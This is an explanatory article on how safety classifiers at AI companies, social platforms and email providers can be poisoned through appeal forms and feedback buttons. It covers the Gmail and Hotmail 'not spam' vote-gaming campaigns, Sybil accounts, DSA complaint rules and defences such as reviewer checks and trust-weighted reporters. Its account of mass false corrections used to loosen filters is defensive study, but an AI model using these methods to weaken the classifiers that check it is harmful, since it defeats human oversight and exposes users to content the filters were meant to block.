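# Poisoning safety classifiers through their own correction and appeal channels

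## How corrections become training data

A safety classifier is a model that scores requests, answers or posts for harm and blocks or reroutes those above a threshold. AI companies run safety classifiers alongside their chatbots, and social media platforms run them over what people post. Classifiers make mistakes, so operators provide correction channels where people can report them, such as appeal forms, thumbs-down buttons and, in email, the "not spam" button. If the operator trains the next version of the classifier on those corrections, outsiders have some influence over what it blocks. People who want it to block less can then send false corrections, which is a form of data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from.

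### Thresholds and errors

The classifier gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold below which items go through. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful content that the classifier catches, so a classifier that catches 95 of 100 harmful requests has a recall of 95%.

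Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 requests arrive in a day and 100 of them are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones, about 2,000. At a higher threshold, it catches 80 and blocks 0.2% of the harmless ones, about 200. Because harmful requests are so rare, wrongful blocks outnumber correct ones at both thresholds, and most people whose requests are blocked have a fair complaint.

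Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

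Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator has to retrain the classifier on new examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless". This has to be repeated because what people write keeps changing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, lists such drift as a reason to retrain. *The War Against Spam*, an early account from Google by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, found that the source and content of a dedicated email spam campaign can change by the hour. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem at the security company Sangfor. Staff used to discover each new threat, triage it, label fresh data, retrain the filter and redeploy it, which took from a few days to a couple of weeks.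 An automated pipeline now does this in 16 to 24 hours.

User corrections are a cheap and good source of labels. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, simulated deployments of a small safety classifier on three benchmarks. Without corrections it scored 0.818 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false positives and false negatives. With corrections it scored 0.962, and when the researchers flipped one in five of the reported labels at random, it still scored 0.917. An operator that stops accepting corrections would therefore lose a good deal of performance, and even error-prone corrections seem worth having. Random flips are a mild test, though, because they are scattered across the data, whereas a coordinated campaign would put all its false labels on the same kind of content.

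### One blocked request, from submission to release

Suppose a person pastes a lab report into a chatbot and asks what the bacterium named in it means for their treatment. The biology classifier scores the request above the threshold, so the system passes it to a weaker model.

A correction begins when a person presses a feedback button or files an appeal, which is a request to have the decision reviewed. They may add a sentence of explanation. Anthropic offers a "Send feedback" option for this and tells users, in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, that reports of wrong blocks help the company narrow its safeguards.

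At review, a person or another model re-examines the request. A decision to reverse the classifier is called an overturn. Review matters even if every submitter is honest, because users may disagree, misattribute failures or "report preferences as safety concerns", as Kim and colleagues put it. An operator can also skip review and use the user's click as the label. For example, Gmail's early sender-reputation system counted users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks alongside its own automatic verdicts.

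Operators use the corrections that pass review to retrain the classifier. In the simplest case, the lab-report question enters the training set with the label "harmless", and the next version gives it and similar questions lower scores. Many operators use corrections less directly. To cut false positives in Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from safeguarded content, asked experts for comments, built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. At Sangfor, staff confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples of it, which the pipeline uses to generate about 4,000 synthetic training samples. With these methods, a single report affects the classifier less directly,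 but whatever the reviewer approves, including mistakes, is multiplied in the training data.

Before releasing the new version into service, a careful operator tests it on a holdout set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used only for testing. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes such a check for a system that sorts documents, not one used for safety. Automatically retrained models wait in a queue for review, and a candidate is held back if it does worse than the current model on a frozen test set or on any class that the operator has marked as critical. If the lab-report correction is included in the released version, the next person with a similar question gets an answer from the stronger model.

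### Remedy and training label

Overturning a decision can restore a person's access, post or account, and it can also supply a training label. Operators often do only the first. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a form that banned users can use to ask staff to review their ban, and it mentions no link to training. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, likewise requires a platform that receives a well-founded complaint to reverse its decision "without undue delay", but this duty does not specify what happens to the filter.

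In one Facebook case, successful appeals did not correct the automated system that was removing the posts. A user in Colombia had posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, and a human reviewer wrongly added the image to a bank that Meta uses to automatically remove matching images. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, 215 users appealed removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. The image nevertheless stayed in the bank, and the system kept removing copies, until the case reached the Board. An image bank only matches copies and does not learn, but a classifier would similarly repeat its errors if its operator never retrained it on overturned decisions.

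Meta responded by tying appeals more closely to the filter. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement on a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals, so staff can review it again. This would have caught the cartoon early. It also gives each successful appeal more influence, so an attacker needs to win fewer of them to change the filter's behavior.

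There are good reasons not to turn every overturned decision directly into a training label. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, list ways an appeal can succeed without showing that the original decision was wrong: the reviewer erred, the user supplied new evidence, the policy changed in the meantime, or the platform restored the content out of goodwill. Suppose a user appeals a blocked virology question and proves that they work in a licensed laboratory. Restoring access may be right for that user. But a training label applies to the text of the question, and the operator may still want to block the same text from an unverified user. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, confirmed errors "initiate investigation; they never modify an active policy automatically".

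### The attacker's aim, means and limits

Most attempts to get past a safety classifier are evasion, which means disguising an input so that a finished model misjudges it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards, are a form of evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, so it still blocks the same request without the disguise. Successful poisoning changes the next version for everyone, including people who had no part in the attack and need no disguise.

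*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey drawing on anti-abuse work at Google, distinguishes two kinds of poisoning. Model skewing moves the boundary between allowed and blocked content in the attacker's favour, as when spammers report their own mail to Gmail as "not spam". A similar campaign against a chatbot's filter would flood the operator with claims that harmful requests were harmless. Feedback weaponization uses false reports to get innocent people or content blocked, for example by reporting a rival's harmless posts on a social platform as harmful.

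The attacker who matters most for a correction channel wants to loosen the filter for one kind of content. NIST calls this an integrity violation, as distinct from an availability attack, which would degrade the service for everyone. This attacker has reason to leave the rest of the filter alone, since a general failure would be easy to notice.

The attacker can open accounts, including Sybil accounts, which one party runs while posing as several independent people. They can send requests, see which ones the system blocks, submit corrections and write persuasive text for whoever reviews them. The attacker has no access to the training system, so they must rely on corrections rather than edit the training set, the model or its code directly, as an employee or intruder with access could. They also do not know how much weight a correction carries.

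Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoners who control the labels on their examples from poisoners who do not. A person filing an appeal falls between the two, because they propose a label but a reviewer decides whether to accept it. If the operator skips review, the person filing the appeal controls the label.

In the winter of 2021–22, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024, *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*) held design workshops with 18 participants, five of them moderators. One moderator wanted to review the posts that a detector had flagged and mark those that were not hate speech, as feedback for the model, but warned that communities "will just go through and flag everything they don't agree as not hateful". This was a prediction from a very small group. However, checks for fake accounts would not find such a community if its members were real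 people, each with one account, who sincerely thought the rule was wrong.

### Why appeals pull towards a looser filter

People appeal when a classifier blocks their requests. Someone whose harmful request went through has no reason to report it, and in a private chat there may be no other user who saw it. The operator therefore learns about false positives from appeals, but about almost no false negatives.

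How lopsided a channel is depends on who else can see the classifier's errors. On a social platform, other users can report a post that the classifier missed, and the Digital Services Act also lets them complain when the platform declines to act on a notice. Sangfor learns of misses from its customers. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that paid for the filter but did not type the requests itself. The bank flagged requests for help with gambling that the filter had let through.

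Email has the opposite imbalance, because recipients see the spam that reaches their inbox, but many hardly ever open the spam folder to rescue good mail. Even without an attack on the filter, the spam they see can be mislabeled. Taylor and colleagues explain that if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the operator treats unreported mail as good, most copies enter training with the label "nonspam".

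*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) covers the general problem of labels that arrive only for items the model sorted one way, and warns that it can cripple simple learners such as the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and adjusts its weights only after a mistake. A correction for a harmless item that was blocked subtracts that item's features from the weights, and a correction for a harmful item that was passed adds them. A perceptron trained on appeals alone would only subtract, which would also lower the scores of harmful items that share those features. Modern classifiers train on large mixed sets, which weakens the effect, but appeals still push scores down unless the operator finds harmful examples somewhere else.

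Reviewing appeals does not remove the bias toward "harmless" labels, and reviewers' mistakes can add to it. In the invented example, the strict threshold blocks about 2,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones, and misses 5 harmful ones. If 200 of the blocked harmless requests and 40 of the blocked harmful ones are appealed, and reviewers get one case in ten wrong, the overturned decisions yield 184 new labels, all "harmless" and 4 of them false. Training on the rejected appeals as well partly offsets the bias by adding 56 "harmful" labels, though 20 of those are false. All 240 appeals concern blocked content, so the new labels do not include the 5 harmful requests that the classifier missed.

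The gains that Kim and colleagues measured should be discounted somewhat, because their simulation reported both the classifier's false positives and its false negatives, which an appeal form on a chatbot would not do.

Appeals are also a poor measure of a classifier's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues call user feedback "severely selective" but show that it can still give a lower bound on errors. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, then at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided the reversals corrected real errors. The number of reversals gives no bound on how much harmful content the classifier missed. For that, the platform needs confirmed reports or a sample of what it left up. A filter that becomes more lenient blocks less and draws fewer appeals, so an operator who watches only appeals will mistake the change for an improvement.

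## Correction channels at AI companies and platforms

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask users to report requests that a safety classifier wrongly blocked. Both say these reports help improve their systems, but neither explains how on its help pages. More information is public about appeals against bans and post removals, because Anthropic publishes counts of ban appeals and EU law requires online platforms to report on the complaints they receive.

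### Reports about single requests

Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5. By default, a blocked request goes to a weaker model and the user sees a notice. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic invites reports of wrong blocks to help it narrow its safeguards, as it does for Opus 5. It particularly wants reports of blocks that seem unrelated to its restricted topics or that keep interrupting legitimate work. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory, so text from someone else can set off a block. A reviewer then needs to see that text too, because the user's own message may look harmless.

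A June 2026 post from Anthropic's developer account, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, lists three ways to send these reports: a feedback command in the company's coding tool, a thumbs-down on the notice in its chat app, and an appeal form for developers whose software calls the model directly. The post adds that the reports "help us tune these classifiers". This goes a little further than the help page, but tuning could mean moving a threshold, rewriting the rules or retraining on the reported requests.

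OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 models, automated systems may run extra checks on a request because of its content, or because the account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that looked risky. In the second case, the checks can temporarily apply to the account's requests on any topic. A user who disagrees can press thumbs-down, which OpenAI says "helps improve our systems" but does not immediately lift the account-level checks. If the system keeps blocking a clearly benign request, OpenAI tells the user to contact its support staff with the exact safety message, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description with sensitive details removed.

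Someone who sends OpenAI a false thumbs-down therefore gets no immediate benefit for their own account, which removes one motive for casual abuse but would not deter a campaign to change the next version of the filter. During review, staff could use the request ID to look up what the user actually sent. The user's own redacted description would be a poor basis for a training label.

### Pressure to loosen and tighten Fable 5

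Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later explained that it did this on purpose, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the filter. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model, though it soon got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

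The strongest complaints were about Fable 5 deliberately weakening its answers, without telling users, when they asked for help building advanced AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers objected within hours, and that the company apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson said users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them "as fast as possible".

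Users cannot report a block they do not know about, so a restriction must be visible to produce corrections. But a visible restriction also shows anyone testing the filter which requests set it off. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a post from its developer account, writing that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. In the same post, it promised that the biology and cybersecurity classifiers would trigger less often on harmless requests.

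Anthropic came under the opposite pressure within days. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. According to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, users complained that the classifier blocked many software development tasks. In August the company loosened the biology filter.

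In its announcements, Anthropic does not tie any of these changes to a number of user reports. The episode is still relevant to poisoning because a company that has promised quick relief has a reason to accept complaints readily, and its staff would struggle to pick out a campaign of false reports among so many honest ones.

Anthropic also opened a channel that gives it examples of harmful requests its classifier missed, which appeals do not provide. Security researchers can now submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws, and Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor such submissions around the clock. These examples come from experts looking for failures, so they are not a representative sample of what ordinary users get through.

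### Appeals against account bans

Users appeal a ban to get their account restored, whereas they report a blocked request to claim that the classifier misjudged one exchange. Anthropic publishes counts only for the bans. The table draws on the July update of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) and the hub's editions of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The ban figures start in July 2024.

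| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The last column is simple division, and it is approximate because a user may file an appeal in one half-year and staff may decide it in a later one.

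Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while overturns rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or users may have argued their cases better. A campaign of false appeals that fooled reviewers would also raise the overturn rate, but the figures don't favour that explanation over the ordinary ones. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. On its appeals page, it warns that replies are slower than usual and attributes this to a recent launch and more email.

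Most of these overturns would make poor training labels. Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, but also for opening an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service. If the system wrongly placed someone in an unsupported country, staff who restore the account learn nothing about whether the classifier judged any text correctly. A ban for repeated violations may rest on many requests, and lifting it does not show which of them the classifier misjudged.

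The ban form is also harder to flood than a feedback button, because only someone logged in to a banned account can open it. Any chat app user who gets a fallback notice can press thumbs-down on it. These thumbs-down reports relate more directly to the classifier, but the Transparency Hub doesn't include a count of them.

### Appeals on social platforms and marketplaces

Platforms receive far more appeals than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Almost all moderation decisions (99% in the first half of 2025) enforce the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

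A newer, unofficial count gives a higher reversal rate. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39%. The total leaves out Google Search, which reported another 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged, TikTok 46.2%, and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Some of this spread may reflect how often each company's systems err, but Maynard warns that the services define a complaint differently. The companies also moderate different things, from videos to product listings. Reversals at different companies are therefore not equally good evidence of classifier errors, and an overturn rate is a poor measure of how good the resulting training labels would be.

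If an operator trained on its overturns, how much a poisoning campaign could achieve would depend partly on the total number of overturns. A thousand successful false appeals would make up about 2.4% of Anthropic's overturns in the first half of 2026, but less than 0.01% of the reversals that Maynard counted. These shares understate the risk when all the false appeals concern one topic, because on a rarely discussed subject a thousand wrong labels could outnumber the correct ones even at a very large platform.

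### The duty to hear complaints in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept appeals, so they cannot protect a classifier by closing the appeal form. Article 20, as reproduced by Prighter, gives users at least six months to challenge a decision electronically and free of charge. They can contest removed or hidden posts, suspended accounts and lost advertising income, among other things.

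The platform must give reasons for its answer, and it must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means". The 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's count come to nearly 250,000 a day across all the services. The rule lets software do much of the sorting, and supervision at that scale need not mean that a person reads each complaint closely.

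Users who disagree with the platform's answer can go to an independent body under Article 21. The text published by the Council of the EU requires these bodies to have relevant expertise and to be independent of both sides. They normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and their decisions do not bind the platform. They charge users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, and a user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

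Few people take a dispute that far. Maynard counted 7,770 decided disputes in the second half of 2025, of which 85.5% went against the platform. The Commission's figure for the first half, covering only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, was 52% of closed cases. People with strong cases are probably more likely to continue, so neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Because the rulings come from people outside the company, an operator could still use them to check its own reviewers.

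Under Article 24, platforms must report how many disputes went to the independent bodies, the outcomes, how long the disputes typically took and how often the platform carried out the bodies' decisions. Platforms must also send their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. Articles 20, 21 and 24 do not require a platform to disclose what its classifier learned from a successful complaint.

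The Act pushes platforms to make complaining easy. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to simplify both reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Honest users benefit most from this, but it also makes false reports easier to send. The more likely abuse of this form is feedback weaponization, because the form's purpose is to get content taken down.

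It is unclear how far these duties apply to private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some features of its chat service fall under the Act. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its own report and says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It does not specify there whether blocking a single answer counts as one.

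On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must meet additional duties by January 2027, such as assessing and reducing the risks that its service poses to society (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but this is unsettled. Article 20 of the Act refers to online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines, so the designation does not by itself give someone with a blocked chat request a right to complain.

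### Poisoning and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, deals with training data more directly and covers two problems that a correction channel can cause. One is a feedback loop, with "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. A classifier retrained on appeals fits the description even without an attacker, because people appeal only what it blocked.

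Article 15 also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. The technical solutions only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a developer has a good deal of freedom in how to comply. The article does not list particular measures, such as checking who submitted a correction or testing each new version on a holdout set.

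These rules apply only to high-risk systems, which the law defines mainly through a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a list of regulated products, such as medical devices. A filter on a general-purpose chatbot is not itself on either list, though a filter built into a high-risk system might have to meet the same standard. The EU has postponed the rules until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the listed products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet oblige any AI company to protect its correction channel against poisoning.

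### What the companies leave out

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its help pages whether a user's report becomes a training label directly, becomes one after review, or only helps staff decide which rules to change. How easily an attacker could poison the classifier depends largely on which of these happens. If reports became labels directly, an attacker would mainly need many accounts, whereas with review they would also have to persuade staff. If reports only helped staff decide which rules to change, a reporting campaign could still make a topic a higher priority, but the people writing the rules would decide what to allow.

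Anthropic's August 2026 account of its biology retraining comes closest to showing whether user reports become training labels. The training data came from rewritten rules, and the company did not mention user reports as a source. This suggests that complaints influenced the priorities more than the labels, at least for that classifier. The account does not show how Anthropic handles reports about cybersecurity or other topics, for which users have only the phrase "help us tune these classifiers". OpenAI's wording is even vaguer, since "our systems" could mean the safety classifier, the chatbot or both.

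How a user report could change a classifier also depends on the classifier's type. Anthropic's EU report describes the company's classifiers as Claude models that are either "prompted or specially fine-tuned". A prompted classifier follows written instructions, so a user report can change it only if someone edits those instructions. A fine-tuned classifier has had extra training on examples, and a user report could become one of them. Anthropic does not say in the EU report which classifiers are of which type.

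Outsiders may learn more starting in 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society and how well the company reduces them. A researcher could try to use this right to ask how user feedback changes the filters, although OpenAI might object that the chat function isn't covered by the designation. Anthropic is further from such scrutiny because it says its average monthly users in the EU are well below the 45 million at which a service qualifies for designation.

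A preliminary search found no public case of anyone poisoning an AI company's safety classifier through appeals or feedback buttons. Incident databases, court records and company threat reports were not systematically searched, so a documented case may exist. Even a thorough search could miss attacks, because a false report that succeeds looks like an honest complaint, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publicize it. Anthropic says it faces "coordinated attacks on our safeguards", which it tries to disrupt by charging for some blocked requests, but it does not say whether any of the attackers also send false reports.

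## False "not spam" votes against email filters

Email is the best-documented case of attackers poisoning a filter through its correction channel. Email filters have learned from their users' corrections for more than two decades, and spammers have long tried to exploit this.

### Early tests of Bayesian filters

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were Bayesian. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in good mail, then combines the counts for the words in a new message into a probability that it is spam. Critics said spammers could "poison" these counts by padding their messages with extra words. Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say this worked, while companies selling Bayesian filters said it didn't. He then tested it.

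Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, first attacked it in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then added a hidden remote image, which let the sender see which copies had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past the filter. Turning off remote images defeats this second attack. In both tests he evaded the filter rather than poisoning it.

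Another 2004 test, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, did change the filter. According to Graham-Cumming's review, they added common English words to the spam used to train a filter, which then began to treat those words as signs of spam. Its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one run and from 94% to 84% in another. The labels were correct, so even an honest "spam" report can damage a filter if the attacker wrote the message for that purpose.

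In his 2006 test, Graham-Cumming let a Bayesian filter retrain itself on its own verdicts while it sorted 10,075 emails, mostly good ones, and it caught 99.80% of the spam. He then added spam messages that each contained a single made-up word. The filter correctly classified these as spam, but they increased the total by which it divided each word's count, so real spam words looked less typical of spam. With 341,700 extra messages, the filter caught just under 97% and let through 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages. An attacker would have had to send about 3,400 extra messages for each real spam message delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

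That conclusion applies to attackers who can only send mail, which the filter or its owner then labels. A "not spam" button lets attackers choose the label too.

### Free accounts and pooled votes

Webmail services pool their users' "spam" and "not spam" clicks to train a shared filter. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) explains why. Most people label very few messages, so a filter trained only on one person's clicks would usually perform badly. But anyone can open an account, including spammers who want to mark their own mail "not spam".

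Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, explains why false "not spam" votes were useful to spammers at Gmail, where he had worked on the abuse team. Gmail's sender-reputation system gave users' clicks much more weight than the filter's own verdicts, so that users could correct the filter when it was wrong. This only works with a great many users, so accounts have to be free, and free accounts let spammers vote in bulk, which Hearn says is "not a theoretical problem".

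"Not spam" votes are also scarce. In *Trusting Spam Reporters*, Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009) counted about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day in a sample from one large email provider, but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. A spammer with a few tens of thousands of accounts could match a day's honest "not spam" votes in that sample.

Microsoft alleged a much larger attack of this kind in June 2010, when it sued Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to Hotmail users. It accused them of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and hiring people to mark their spam as legitimate, according to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), a post by the Microsoft manager responsible for safety services. Microsoft had sued Mizhen once before, and he had agreed to pay $2 million to settle that case (Virus Bulletin, *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam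 filter*, 2010).

Such a scheme might also be cheap. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reported that the complaint put the price of ready-made Hotmail accounts as low as $15 per thousand. At that price, a million voters would cost $15,000. Microsoft also alleged that the defendants had joined two of its programs for legitimate senders under false pretences, which gave them detailed data about their own mailings. An attacker can use such data to tell whether the votes are working.

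Hearn says that his team at Google roughly quadrupled the price of bulk Gmail accounts, which sold for about $25 per thousand when the team began working on sign-ups. His slides for a 2012 talk, *Abuse at scale*, date the end of the "bulk signup era" to April 2010, when attackers turned to hijacking existing accounts with stolen passwords. Each day, attackers tried over a million sets of credentials at Google and got into more than 100,000 accounts. Stricter sign-up checks do not stop an attacker who takes over an account that a real person opened years earlier.

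### Catching hijacked accounts by their votes

In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found hijacked accounts voting on a large scale. Spammers used bots to control large collections of these accounts, which both sent spam and voted "not spam" on incoming spam. The researchers called the false voting a vote gaming attack. It caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer. Ramachandran's dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), groups vote gaming with other ways around filters that judge mail by its IP address, such as sending from hijacked address space.

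The provider's data contained evidence of the attack, but Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not detect it. Those methods mostly targeted accounts that sent spam. *BotGraph*, for example, addressed spammers who signed up millions of webmail accounts and sent billions of messages from them. An account can cast false votes without sending anything, and each vote on its own looks like one from an honest user correcting the filter.

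False votes are easier to recognise when examined together. Honest users mark different messages "not spam", such as newsletters, receipts or personal notes, so two strangers' votes seldom overlap much. Accounts controlled by one spammer keep voting for that spammer's mail. If the provider groups accounts by the mail they voted on, the spammer's accounts cluster together, even if each has cast only a few votes.

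Ramachandran and colleagues developed a clustering method that could handle data on this scale. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They rated it nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used against spam-sending bots.

Even at that 0.17% error rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring an honest user's votes does them little harm, but suspending their account could cut them off from their email. A provider can therefore discount suspicious votes on much weaker evidence than it would need to punish the accounts that cast them.

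### The attempts on Gmail in 2017 and 2018

Spammers were still using this attack several years later. In a 2018 survey that used "not spam" campaigns against Gmail as its example of model skewing, Bursztein reported that Google saw at least four large attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein attributed such campaigns to "some of the most advanced spammer groups" and said that Google saw them regularly.

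He does not say whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through, or how Google recognised them. Four is also a minimum, because Google could count only the attempts it noticed. The attempts are good evidence that skilled attackers thought false votes were worth the effort, but they do not show how often the votes worked.

According to Bursztein, Gmail also combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other methods he doesn't name. If an attacker skewed one of them, the others might still have caught the attack. His recommendations include limiting how much any small group can contribute to the training data and keeping a fixed set of examples that each new version must classify correctly.

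Google still uses its users' votes. In its answers to senders' questions, it describes Gmail's spam filters as "machine learning powered by user feedback". A brief web search, which did not cover news archives or research papers, found no later account from a mail provider of a campaign like the ones Bursztein described.

### Giving trusted reporters more weight

Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* explains how the email security company weights each user's vote by that user's record. When a user reports a message, software reduces it to a fingerprint, a short number designed to stay the same if a spammer makes small changes to the text. Each report counts for or against treating that fingerprint as spam, in proportion to how much Cloudmark trusts the reporter. Once the total passes a threshold, Cloudmark blocks matching messages for all its users. If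 trusted users then unblock the message, the total can fall below the threshold, and Cloudmark lifts the block within seconds.

Cloudmark gives new reporters no trust. When the system launched, only a few hand-picked people were highly trusted. When trusted reporters agree that a message is spam, one of the first people to report it receives a small reward. Reporters who disagree with the trusted majority lose trust, and the penalties are harsher than the rewards. Some disagreements are honest, as when one person wants a newsletter and another doesn't. Cloudmark marks the fingerprints of those messages as contested and uses other methods to decide whether they are spam.

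According to Cloudmark, the most common false-feedback attack is spammers trying to unblock a mailing before they send it widely. They would first have to earn trust by correctly reporting other people's spam over a long period, and they would soon lose that trust once they began voting for their own mail. The company says that one or a few trusted accounts could therefore do only negligible damage. The argument is reasonable, but Cloudmark sells the filter, and its white paper does not include a test against simulated attackers.

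Zheleva and colleagues did test a system of this type. They designed their own, partly because few details of Cloudmark's had been published. Each reporter has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1. After a useful "spam" report, the score rises to

*T* + α(1 − *T*),

and after a "not spam" report on a message that the trusted users consider spam, it falls to

*T* − β*T*.

The operator chooses α and β, also between 0 and 1. Reporters gain trust slowly if α is low and lose it quickly if β is high. A reporter can be rewarded only once per period, such as a day, but is penalised for every false "not spam" report.

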